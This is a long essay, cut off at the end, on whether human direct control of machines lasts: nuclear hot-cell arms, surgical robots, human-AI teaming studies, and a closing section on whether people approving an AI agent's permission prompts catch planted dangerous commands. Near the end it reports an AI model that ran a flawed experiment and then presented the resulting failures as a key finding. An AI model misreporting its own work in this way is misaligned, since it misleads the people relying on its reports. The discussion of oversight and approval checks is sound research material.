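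Flatau's solution was to give the remote arms less to do. Electronics and controls accounted for more than 80% of the maintenance, and the laboratory could move them to a building above the tunnel. That would still leave up to 10 hours of ordinary maintenance in every 1,000, which would take 100 to 200 hours by remote control. Flatau therefore proposed dividing the rest of the accelerator into standard modules. A crane would replace a faulty module with a spare, and technicians would repair the faulty one later, when it was less radioactive, or in a hot cell if the repair was urgent. Flatau expected five to ten exchanges a year and wanted each to take no more than two working shifts.

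The modules could also have attached and detached themselves on command, but Flatau thought this might be too expensive, complex and unreliable with several hundred of them. Even a fully automated accelerator would need dexterous arms for the "unplanned and unexpected operations" that were bound to arise. Flatau was reluctant to use arms without force feedback, because operators relying on a poor television picture would often press on the equipment with up to several hundred pounds of force without knowing it.

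The arms also need maintenance. *An Advanced Remotely Maintainable Force-Reflecting Servomanipulator Concept* (Kuban and Martin, 1984) reports that the metal tapes inside electric arms broke after a few hundred hours of use. Replacing a tape remotely was almost impossible, so the workers who repaired the arms received a significant dose of radiation. Kuban and Martin designed an arm with gears instead of tapes, built from modules light enough for another arm of the same kind to replace. The gears added friction, which makes small forces harder to feel, so the designers used software to compensate.

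### Moving and waiting

A hot-cell operator sits close to the work and sees the result of each movement at once, so the eightfold penalty comes from the loss of dexterity, touch and a clear view. Over longer distances, latency adds to the penalty.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the leader and follower parts of a simple manipulator. Without being told to, most operators soon began to make a movement, wait to see its effect, and then make another. A person who keeps moving during the delay is relying on an out-of-date view and may overshoot the target before seeing the arm reach it.

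Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grip. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) tried the same thing with an Argonne arm that had all six motions, after switching off its force reflection. Black ran a video tape through two recorders placed some distance apart, so the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They too moved and waited, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay.

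Both researchers found that the total time rose in a straight line with the number of waits. In Black's tests, each wait added slightly more than the length of the delay, so a good minimum estimate is

T = T₀ + n × d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, n is the number of waits and d is the delay. Suppose an operator can move a peg in 6 seconds without a delay, and makes 14 moves with a wait after each. With Black's delay, the task takes

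6 + 14 × 3.5 = 55 seconds,

or about nine times as long. The same 14 moves would take about 42 seconds on the Moon, where the delay is 2.6 seconds. On Mars, where a signal takes at least three minutes each way, they would take at least 84 minutes.

Nobody can shorten the delay to Mars, so the operator has to save time by waiting less often. Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control makes this possible by letting the remote machine work towards a subgoal by itself. If two commands could replace the 14 moves, the Mars task might take about 12 minutes.

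Precise work needs more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore adds the same number of waits whether it falls from 8 millimetres to 4 or from 4 to 2. Black's students lost the most time in the final positioning. Without a delay, they had learned to judge depth on the flat screen by moving the object back and forth around its target, but this was useless when the picture was late.

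The arm also copied movements that the students did not intend, and even their breathing could shift it while they waited. Sometimes they pressed the gripper down so hard that it could not move sideways. They could not feel this, so they might go through several waits before finding the problem. Force reflection would have helped, but Ferrell had shown that it can make the arms unstable when there is a delay. The delayed force moves the operator's hand, which sends the follower an unintended command. Black suggested displaying the force on a screen instead and adding a brake to hold the arm still during each wait.

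Short delays are much less disruptive. According to Bicker, operators can work continuously with delays of less than about 0.3 seconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study meant for remote surgery, found that people began to alternate between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. When the experimenters made them keep up a set pace, they became less accurate and some could not finish in time. Pausing is therefore a sensible response to delay, and a rushed operator will make more mistakes.

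### What nuclear sites have automated

Nuclear sites still rely heavily on people for difficult work, nearly eighty years after Argonne's first copying arms. Sellafield, in north-west England, has hundreds of disused glove boxes to clean up and dispose of, some of them 60 years old and hard to reach. The Herdwick's *World first demonstration at Sellafield as robotic arm operated* (2025) reported that specialists had operated a robotic arm inside an active nuclear glove box for the first time in the world.

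Other recent projects help people work from further away. Operators in an immersive room at a science park in Whitehaven have controlled a robot at Sellafield, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield Ltd and AtkinsRéalis reach new robotics milestone* calls this an industry first. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes four-legged robots that inspect places where workers would face radiation or other hazards. According to World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning*, a robotics centre in West Cumbria gained another immersive facility in August 2026, where specialists can plan and carry out clean-up work. Most of these projects give operators a better view or a longer reach and leave them in charge.

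Waste sorting is closer to autonomy. Because sorting radioactive waste by hand is dangerous, British sites put mixed waste into one of the more hazardous categories, even if much of it could go somewhere cheaper. *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* (June 2025) describes Auto-SAS, a system that will use sensors to classify each item and robot arms to send it to the right place. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has committed up to £9.5 million over four years and thinks the technology could save hundreds of millions of pounds.

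The developers have until August 2027 to get Auto-SAS working without radioactive material. According to PoliticsHome, a demonstration is due in early 2028 at Oldbury, a former nuclear power station in Gloucestershire. In World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks*, the authority calls the project "a stepping-stone to the routine use of autonomous systems", so routine use is still some way off.

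The main obstacle is unpredictability. Flatau could rearrange an accelerator to suit remote arms, but clean-up crews work in buildings that were not designed for them, and old glove boxes may contain contaminated pipework, cables or sharp objects. *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025) explains that conventional programming works poorly in such conditions, so an operator has to intervene continuously, which is tiring and slow. It proposes recording operators' movements, the forces they use and their surroundings, then using the data to train a robot that could replace them in repetitive tasks.

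### Whether hot cells are evidence of stability

Direct control has survived in hot cells even though the work takes about eight times as long. People keep using slow methods when they have nothing better, so this doesn't prove that they will accept slower work to stay in charge, as someone who wants AI to remain a tool might argue.

We can learn little from a historical case about whether direct control is stable unless people had a workable autonomous alternative and a strong reason to choose it. If they kept direct control anyway, something other than necessity preserved it, such as law, professional standards or better results. If they switched, the case is evidence against stability.

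Hot cells fail this test because there was no autonomous alternative. A machine that could do the work by itself at the speed of a human hand would have been extremely attractive, but for most of the period nobody could build one that could replace an operator's judgement in dealing with a jammed bolt or a dropped flask. The realistic choices were to use remote arms, expose a worker to radiation, or leave the job undone.

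Factories were able to automate much earlier. Martin and Hamel describe how industrial robots, which share many components with remote arms, replaced production workers in orderly surroundings because they were faster, cheaper and did not get tired. Those workers had used their own hands, so the robots did not replace teleoperation. But the change suggests that employers were willing to replace people once a machine could do their physical work, and that hot-cell operators kept their jobs because their work was irregular.

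Auto-SAS may provide a better test. If the demonstration succeeds, nuclear sites will have an autonomous way to sort waste and a large financial reason to adopt it. The pressure to automate will still be milder than in the software industry, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority is a public body with no rival that could take its work by automating sooner. Automation would also make sorting safer for workers, so safety and cost both favour it. Supporters of tool AI, by contrast, are asking companies to accept higher costs for safety.

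### How far the comparison with AI holds

Waits add up in the same way when an AI agent stops for permission. If an agent asks 50 times and its user takes 20 seconds to notice and answer each prompt, the waits add nearly 17 minutes, however fast the agent is. Approving a whole plan saves time, as sending a rover a subgoal does, but it carries a similar risk that something will go wrong before the next check.

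Someone who approves a command without seeing what it changed is a little like Flatau's operator, pressing on an accelerator without feeling it. Better displays might make direct control of AI quicker and safer, as force reflection did for remote arms. But Goertz was restoring a sense of touch that his operators already had. People have no comparable sense for an error in 10,000 lines of code, so a similar gain will probably be harder to achieve with AI tools.

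The measured penalties don't transfer to AI. An eightfold penalty means that a person using remote arms takes eight times as long as the same person using bare hands. For AI, the relevant comparison is between a person directing a system and the system working alone, and it will change as the system improves. Manipulators slowed down the people doing hot-cell work, but with a capable agent, the person is more likely to cause the delay.

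A company using AI agents also has much less reason to put up with a large delay than a nuclear laboratory did. Everyone involved knew that sending people into the cell instead of using remote arms would injure the laboratory's own staff. A company that stops reviewing an agent's actions saves money immediately, and any harm may come later or fall on strangers.

A remote arm also has no plan, whereas someone directing a very capable AI may depend on it for the plan. Goertz's arms are good evidence that people can control a powerful machine through a shielding wall when they understand the job themselves. They provide no evidence about whether people could control an AI that understands the job better than they do.

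## Why surgeons still control surgical robots

Surgery is a better test than hot-cell work of whether direct control can last, because machines that cut on their own have existed for some operations since the 1990s. Most surgical robots still copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, and hospitals use them for more operations every year. This could encourage supporters of tool AI, but only if surgeons remain at the controls for a more lasting reason than a lack of capable machines.

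### Operating through a console

The best-established surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. The surgeon sits at a console a short distance from the patient and looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. The hand controls act as leader arms. Three or four follower arms hold the camera and the instruments, which enter through small incisions and bend like wrists.

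Software scales down the surgeon's movements. At a setting of three to one, moving a hand 15 millimetres moves the instrument 5, and a slip of 1.5 millimetres becomes one of half a millimetre. The software also filters out tremor, the fast, tiny shaking of a human hand, and lets slower movements through. The surgeon still chooses where to cut, and neither function stops a surgeon who mistakes one duct for another from cutting the wrong one.

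Force feedback is a recent addition to surgical robots, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Surgeons using da Vinci robots worked for two decades mainly by watching how the tissue stretched, although Goertz had thought force feedback essential for remote arms.

Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025. Intuitive (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that 11,710 systems were installed as of 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026) reports that surgeons were performing more than 10,000 da Vinci operations a day by the third quarter. Surgeons still direct every cut with the newest model, which has over 10,000 times the computing power of the one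 before it.

### Two designs from the 1990s

ROBODOC, which surgeons first used on a patient in 1992, milled a cavity in the thigh bone to hold an artificial hip. The surgeon planned the cavity on a computer, using a scan of the patient, and then matched the plan to the position of the real bone. The robot then did the milling by itself while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it. A successor, the TSolution One, still works this way. In the terms used for AI agents, the surgeon is in the loop when approving the whole plan and on the loop while the robot carries it out.

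The surgeon-driven design began with AESOP, an arm that held the camera during keyhole surgery. In 1993 it became the first surgical robot to receive clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its maker, Computer Motion, later built ZEUS, a leader-follower system that competed with the da Vinci until Intuitive bought the company in 2003.

Leader-follower robots came to dominate soft-tissue surgery, probably because soft tissue is harder to plan for than bone. Bone keeps its shape, so a week-old scan is still accurate, and staff can hold the leg in place. A bowel moves when the patient breathes, changes shape when an instrument touches it, and may bleed, hiding what the surgeon was about to cut. The surgeon therefore has to work out much of the plan during the operation, which a milling program could not do.

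### Operating from 2,800 kilometres away

A surgeon working through a console can operate on a patient in another building. In 2001, surgeons in New York used the ZEUS robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Remote surgery progressed slowly over the next twenty years, perhaps because robots were limited and networks were unreliable. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 kidney and prostate operations at distances of 450 to 2,200 kilometres. All 18 succeeded, but the study had no comparison group.

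Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, ran the first randomised trial. They screened 381 patients at five Chinese hospitals and randomly assigned 72, half to a remote surgeon and half to a surgeon in the same hospital. Each patient needed either their prostate or a kidney tumour removed, and both groups had the same kind of robot. In the remote group, surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in Urumqi, Harbin, Hangzhou and Hefei, 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing.

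The average round-trip delay on the network ranged from 20.1 milliseconds on the Hefei route to 47.5 on the Urumqi route. Processing and displaying the video had added about 40 milliseconds in the earlier trial. Even with that added, the total is well below 200 milliseconds, a delay surgeons are thought not to notice.

An operation counted as a success if it went ahead as scheduled, followed the planned steps, did no obvious damage to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, and did not switch to another method. Switching from the remote surgeon to the local one counted as a failure. Wang and colleagues tested whether telesurgery was "non-inferior", meaning it lowered the chance of success by no more than ten percentage points.

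After the researchers estimated results for patients who withdrew, all 36 patients in the telesurgery group counted as successes, against 34 of 36 in the local group. The only failure they observed was in the local group. Equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised, and the operation took place three days later. After allowing for differences between surgeons, they estimated that telesurgery raised the chance of success by 0.02, with a 95% credible interval from −0.03 to 0.15. Telesurgery passed the test because the whole interval lies above −0.1.

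Remote operations took a median of 151.5 minutes and local ones 135, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cancer cells remained at the edge of the removed tissue in 3% of remote cases and 16% of local ones, but there were too few patients to support a conclusion. Surgeons rated the remote work as less demanding, though they knew which kind of operation they were doing.

The trial was small for a question about rare failures. Only 32 patients actually had telesurgery. If it failed 9% of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 32 successes in a row:

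0.91^32 ≈ 0.05

The margin was also generous, since telesurgery could have passed with a 90% success rate even if local surgery always succeeded. The surgical teams judged success themselves, at least one author worked for the robot's manufacturer, and follow-up lasted only six weeks. Nine patients withdrew, mostly because they did not trust Chinese-made robots or remote surgery, and most of them chose a da Vinci robot instead.

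Conditions were better than many hospitals could provide. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, engineers tested the dedicated lines beforehand, and a local surgeon stood by at a second console beside the patient. Telesurgery therefore used more skilled staff than an ordinary operation. It can't yet replace the surgeon in the room, though it could help a town that has a competent surgeon but no specialist.

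Distance added little or nothing to the time the operations took. The trial shows that a person can direct delicate work across a country if the network is fast enough, which removes one of the two reasons Sheridan gave for supervisory control. Both groups of surgeons used robots, so the trial did not measure how much slower robotic surgery is than surgery by hand.

### What the FDA has cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched nearly 38,000 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. Fifteen of these were older machines that had gained new functions. They rated the robots on a scale of five levels of autonomy and found none at the top two. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* explains what a robot would have to do to reach those levels.

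| Level | What the machine does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | The da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out programmed actions within one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | The TSolution One |
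| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with very little human intervention | 0 | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | None |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take samples from the prostate and extract hair follicles for transplants. Only one of them was new in the period, and the FDA cleared it in 2015. Level 2 has grown since 2017, so autonomy is increasing, but slowly.

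These figures count robot models, not operations, and they depend on what counts as a robot and how the levels are defined. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 of a similar scale. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon chooses the settings and fixes the eye in position, and lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it. It also describes radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Lee and colleagues list no eye lasers or radiosurgery machines at levels 2 or 3, so anyone who looks only at their table will underestimate how often machines already alter human tissue without a hand guiding them.

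The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the grounds that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every system it has cleared. This fairly describes the da Vinci, but not a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

### Robots that work on soft tissue alone

The most impressive attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery is SRT-H, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested in 2025. It learned from recordings of people operating on pig tissue. One neural network converts the camera image into a written instruction for the next step, such as clipping a duct, and a second turns that instruction into movements. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can correct the robot by speaking to it.

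SRT-H carried out the 17 steps of a gallbladder removal that clip and cut the duct and artery connecting the gallbladder to the body. It completed every step on eight sets of pig organs without anyone steering it, though more slowly than an expert surgeon. This is a major advance on milling to a fixed plan, because the robot had to adapt to differences in anatomy and recover from its own mistakes.

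The organs had been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Other robots have performed particular tasks autonomously. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in May 2026, mentions STAR, which stitched together sections of pig intestine, and recent demonstrations of robots that delivered treatment beneath the retina or into blood vessels. It also reports the first evaluation in people of a cataract surgery robot. It concludes that surgical robots "remain fundamentally human-in-the-loop", with only limited autonomy for particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review of AI in chest cancer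 surgery, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

### Technical difficulty and irreversible harm

Technical difficulty best explains why surgeons still do most soft-tissue surgery. Machines took over cutting where people could measure the target beforehand and keep it still, as with a clamped bone or an eye docked to the machine. AquaBeam is an exception to the rule that machines cut only hard or fixed tissue. It cuts the prostate, which is soft, but the surgeon can map the prostate with ultrasound and mark what to remove just before the water jet starts. Automation seems to depend on whether someone can finish the plan before the cutting begins.

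Fear of irreversible harm can't explain this pattern by itself, because surgeons already let machines remove corneal tissue with a laser and deliver radiation to the brain, neither of which can be undone. Surgeons insist on approving the plan and being able to stop the machine, so the risk of harm may explain why a surgeon is present, but not why the surgeon has to steer the machine.

Harm also makes the technical problem harder by raising the standard that a robot must meet. Suppose a robot performs each of 17 steps correctly 99% of the time, and a mistake in any of them injures the patient. The chance that it completes the operation safely is

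0.99^17 ≈ 84%

so it would injure about one patient in six. To injure fewer than one in a thousand, it could make a mistake in only about one step in 17,000. A robot that can detect and repair its mistakes does not need such accurate steps, which makes SRT-H's ability to recover particularly valuable. But a mistake such as cutting the wrong duct may leave nothing that the robot can repair.

Technical difficulty can't be the whole reason surgeons still control robots in bone surgery. Hospitals have had a machine that can mill bone by itself for more than thirty years, yet many of the common orthopaedic robots only guide or restrain the surgeon's tool. The Mako, for example, keeps the tool within planned limits during knee and hip replacements. Think Surgical already sold a robot that mills bone, the TSolution One, when it gained clearance in 2023 for a smaller device called the TMINI. The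 surgeon holds the TMINI, and it automatically corrects for movements of the hand.

This is some evidence that direct control can persist even when a workable alternative exists, evidence that hot cells could not provide. It is weaker evidence that surgeons or patients value control for its own sake, because a handheld tool might be cheaper or quicker to set up, and the clearance records do not show which design gives better results. Eye surgeons, by contrast, accepted a machine that can shape a cornea more accurately than any hand, so doctors seem willing to give up the cutting when a machine does it clearly better.

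### Liability and clearance

Lee and colleagues observe that robots at levels 2 and 3 require the surgeon to review and choose what the machine will do. The surgeon therefore remains responsible, much as with a da Vinci. Liability alone does not seem to explain why surgeons still steer, because it did not prevent autonomous bone milling. It may still discourage companies from selling a robot that operates with no surgeon in charge, since the company would be the obvious target for a lawsuit. But no such robot is ready for soft tissue, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the obstacle is legal or technical.

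The FDA treats all the robots in the review as moderate-risk devices. It cleared 44 of the 49 through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route favours small changes to existing designs, but a new kind of device can take another route, called De Novo. AquaBeam, which cuts soft tissue autonomously, entered the market that way, so the clearance process evidently does not rule out such devices.

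The process has not always required much evidence from patients, either. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical data, including all three at level 3 but just 13 of the 42 at level 1. More autonomous robots may have faced a higher standard, although three robots are too few to show a pattern.

Clearance could become a much larger obstacle at levels 4 and 5. Some experts expect the FDA to classify such robots as high-risk, which would require its most demanding form of approval and might keep small companies out. A robot that made its own decisions might also count as practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. The review includes only robots that obtained clearance, so it can't show how far these prospects have already discouraged developers from pursuing autonomous designs.

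### Payment and the cost of a surgeon

Intuitive earns about $1,860 from instruments and accessories each time a surgeon uses a da Vinci, according to Bannon. Most of its revenue comes from repeat sales like these, so it has a strong incentive to increase the number of operations and no obvious incentive to replace the surgeons who choose its robots. That might make Intuitive slow to develop an autonomous robot, but it would not stop a competitor from developing one.

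Hospitals, at least in the United States, may also have little to gain from autonomous robots. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays surgeons separately from hospitals, so a hospital that bought an autonomous robot would not automatically keep the surgeon's fee. Payment rules do affect the surgical robot business. For example, a change in Chinese policy will sharply reduce what Intuitive can charge for instruments there. But testing this explanation would require comparing hospitals that would keep the saving with hospitals that would not, and the available evidence includes no such comparison.

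It is easier to question the claim that one surgeon costs too little to be worth removing. Intuitive plans to make its instruments cheaper to use and expects hospitals to do more operations as a result. Together with the Chinese change, this should reduce its instrument revenue per operation by 3% to 5%, or roughly $56 to $93. If savings of that size influence hospitals, there should also be demand for saving two and a half hours of a surgeon's time.

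*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* puts the world's unmet need for surgery at about 143 million operations a year, about 46 times the number that da Vinci surgeons performed in 2025. Many of those patients lack an anaesthetist or an equipped operating theatre as well as a surgeon, so a robot costing millions of dollars would not help most of them. But a shortage this large also gives health systems a strong reason to want machines that need fewer surgeons.

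The saving is small for now because today's autonomous machines still occupy the surgeon. Someone who must watch a robot throughout an operation is no freer than someone who steers it. The saving begins when one surgeon can supervise several operations at once. Suppose a surgeon oversees three robots, and each independently needs a person to take over for 10% of the time. The chance that at least two need help at the same moment is

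3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

so in a set of operations lasting 150 minutes, some patient would be without a surgeon for about four minutes. That is unacceptable if the patient is bleeding. If each robot needed help only 1% of the time, the figure would fall to about 0.03%, or less than three seconds. Technical reliability therefore determines how much money autonomy can save, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

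The need for speed creates less pressure for autonomy in surgery than in software. A programming agent finishes its work and then waits for approval, whereas a da Vinci robot moves with its surgeon. The pace depends on the tissue as well as the surgeon, and SRT-H was slower than an expert. Gwern's argument that a human step becomes the bottleneck will apply to surgery only if robots can safely operate much faster than people. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) attributes the interest in autonomous surgery to hopes of greater precision, fewer errors and better outcomes, not to time savings.

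The remaining explanations would be much easier to test if a robot could remove a living patient's gallbladder on its own as safely as a good surgeon. Hospitals under different liability and payment rules could then choose between that robot and one steered by a surgeon. If surgeons kept steering wherever the law made them responsible and stopped elsewhere, liability would be the likely cause. If they stopped almost everywhere, it would mean the da Vinci had succeeded for so long mainly because no machine could do the job alone.

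## What a person in the loop adds and what a person misses

People who want a human in the loop expect that person to improve the result, to stop the machine from doing harm, or both. Someone could be valuable at one of these jobs and useless at the other, and researchers have mostly tested them separately. A surgeon at a da Vinci console improves the result because no machine can yet do the operation alone. In chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, we can see what happens to a human partner's contribution after the machine has caught up.

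### From advantage to handicap in chess

In the late 1990s Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program but chooses the moves. Freestyle tournaments later allowed teams and any number of computers. According to Gwern, the human share of the work shrank over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were often much weaker than grandmasters let the programs do most of the playing, and won by picking well among their suggestions. Around 2007, by his estimate, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* dates the eight biggest freestyle tournaments to between 2005 and 2008, on either side of Gwern's turning point.

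A partner can become a handicap without playing any worse. Suppose a program makes 50 poor moves in 1,000. Its partner corrects 20 of them but also replaces 10 good moves with poor ones, so the team makes

50 − 20 + 10 = 40 poor moves.

A few years later, the program makes only 5 mistakes. If the human partner corrects 2 of them but still spoils 10 good moves, the team makes 13 mistakes, and the program would do better alone.

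Some chess players dispute that this has happened. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that the strongest player in the world is still a person with a dedicated machine and an opening repertoire developed over years, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, would have struggled to win a single game against such a player. This is an opinion rather than a match result, but it is plausible for correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move. It also agrees with Gwern that the person's remaining value lies in preparation.

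Gwern extends the argument to airliners. Human error now causes the great majority of airliner accidents, and he doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. Accident figures can't show whether he is right, because they include the crashes that pilots cause but not the ones they prevent.

### Deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

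g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that the team is 5 points ahead.

On average, teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, so the AI helped. But the teams scored 0.23 below the better partner working alone, so an employer who cared only about the score should have used that partner without the other. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better.

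One set of experiments in the review used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, people will become less able to overrule an AI usefully on the tasks where it becomes better than they are.

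In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Karnofsky's tool would work the same way, so the results are directly relevant to his proposal. But the AI systems were mostly simple classifiers and much weaker than today's models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found similar results. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this review,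 and the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

The participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that the typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never found out which answers were right. In the few studies that gave this feedback, teams did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12). Without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People can apparently use an AI's explanations well only if they can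 find out whether those explanations are reliable.

No study in that set varied only the feedback, so the evidence is tentative. It is still discouraging for people who approve an agent's commands, because they rarely get such feedback. A bad command may cause damage weeks later, and the person who approved it may never hear about it.

A person who is no more accurate than an AI can still add something if the two make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people judged items about AI safety correctly 62.5% of the time and an AI model did so 65.3% of the time, but they got different items wrong. The panels' mistakes also overlapped less with the model's than those of a rival company's model did, which is a good argument for having a person check an AI's work instead of a second AI. A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer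 when the panel and the model disagreed, would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than either. No real referee is perfect, and when people saw the model's answers, their accuracy changed by only a few points and sometimes fell.

### Directing research

Deciding which experiment to run next seems like a judgement that people should keep. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement on eight problems in AI research. A programming agent wrote and ran all the code, while a "researcher", either a human expert or an AI model, only told the agent what to try and interpreted the results. The study therefore compares people directing a capable tool with AI models doing the same job.

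Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and kept the best attempt. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. They scored each model by

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a given score / model's computing time to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

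The problems suited the models because each came with a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two earlier models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The best experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

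Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found that none of the models' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is little evidence that human researchers are more inventive. It matters more that somebody else had chosen the problems the models worked on.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the models on its own everyday work and got much less favorable results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in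 which it gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, drew a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to follow it.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. TasteVal supplied a fixed problem and a number to improve. Epoch's tasks required the models to work out what a good result would look like, which its staff already knew. The set of tasks that need a person is shrinking, though. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

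AI companies seem to divide the work in a similar way. *rTaste* (2026) cites METR, which looked inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that agents were choosing research directions or deciding how to spend money. The companies may think agents would make these decisions badly, or they may want to keep making them themselves.

### Whether approval stops dangerous commands

Even if a programmer adds nothing to an agent's code, refusing a single command that would wipe a customer database could justify all the permission prompts. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how often people refuse such commands.

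A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with the agent in a test environment, approving or refusing its requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran auto mode's automated check on the same commands.

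The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

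Using both the automated check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone, and the person would have had to answer every prompt. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed (5%) than the ones it blocked (15%).

People did worse as the prompts accumulated. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. The expected number of misses is

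misses = number of dangerous commands × (1 − detection rate)

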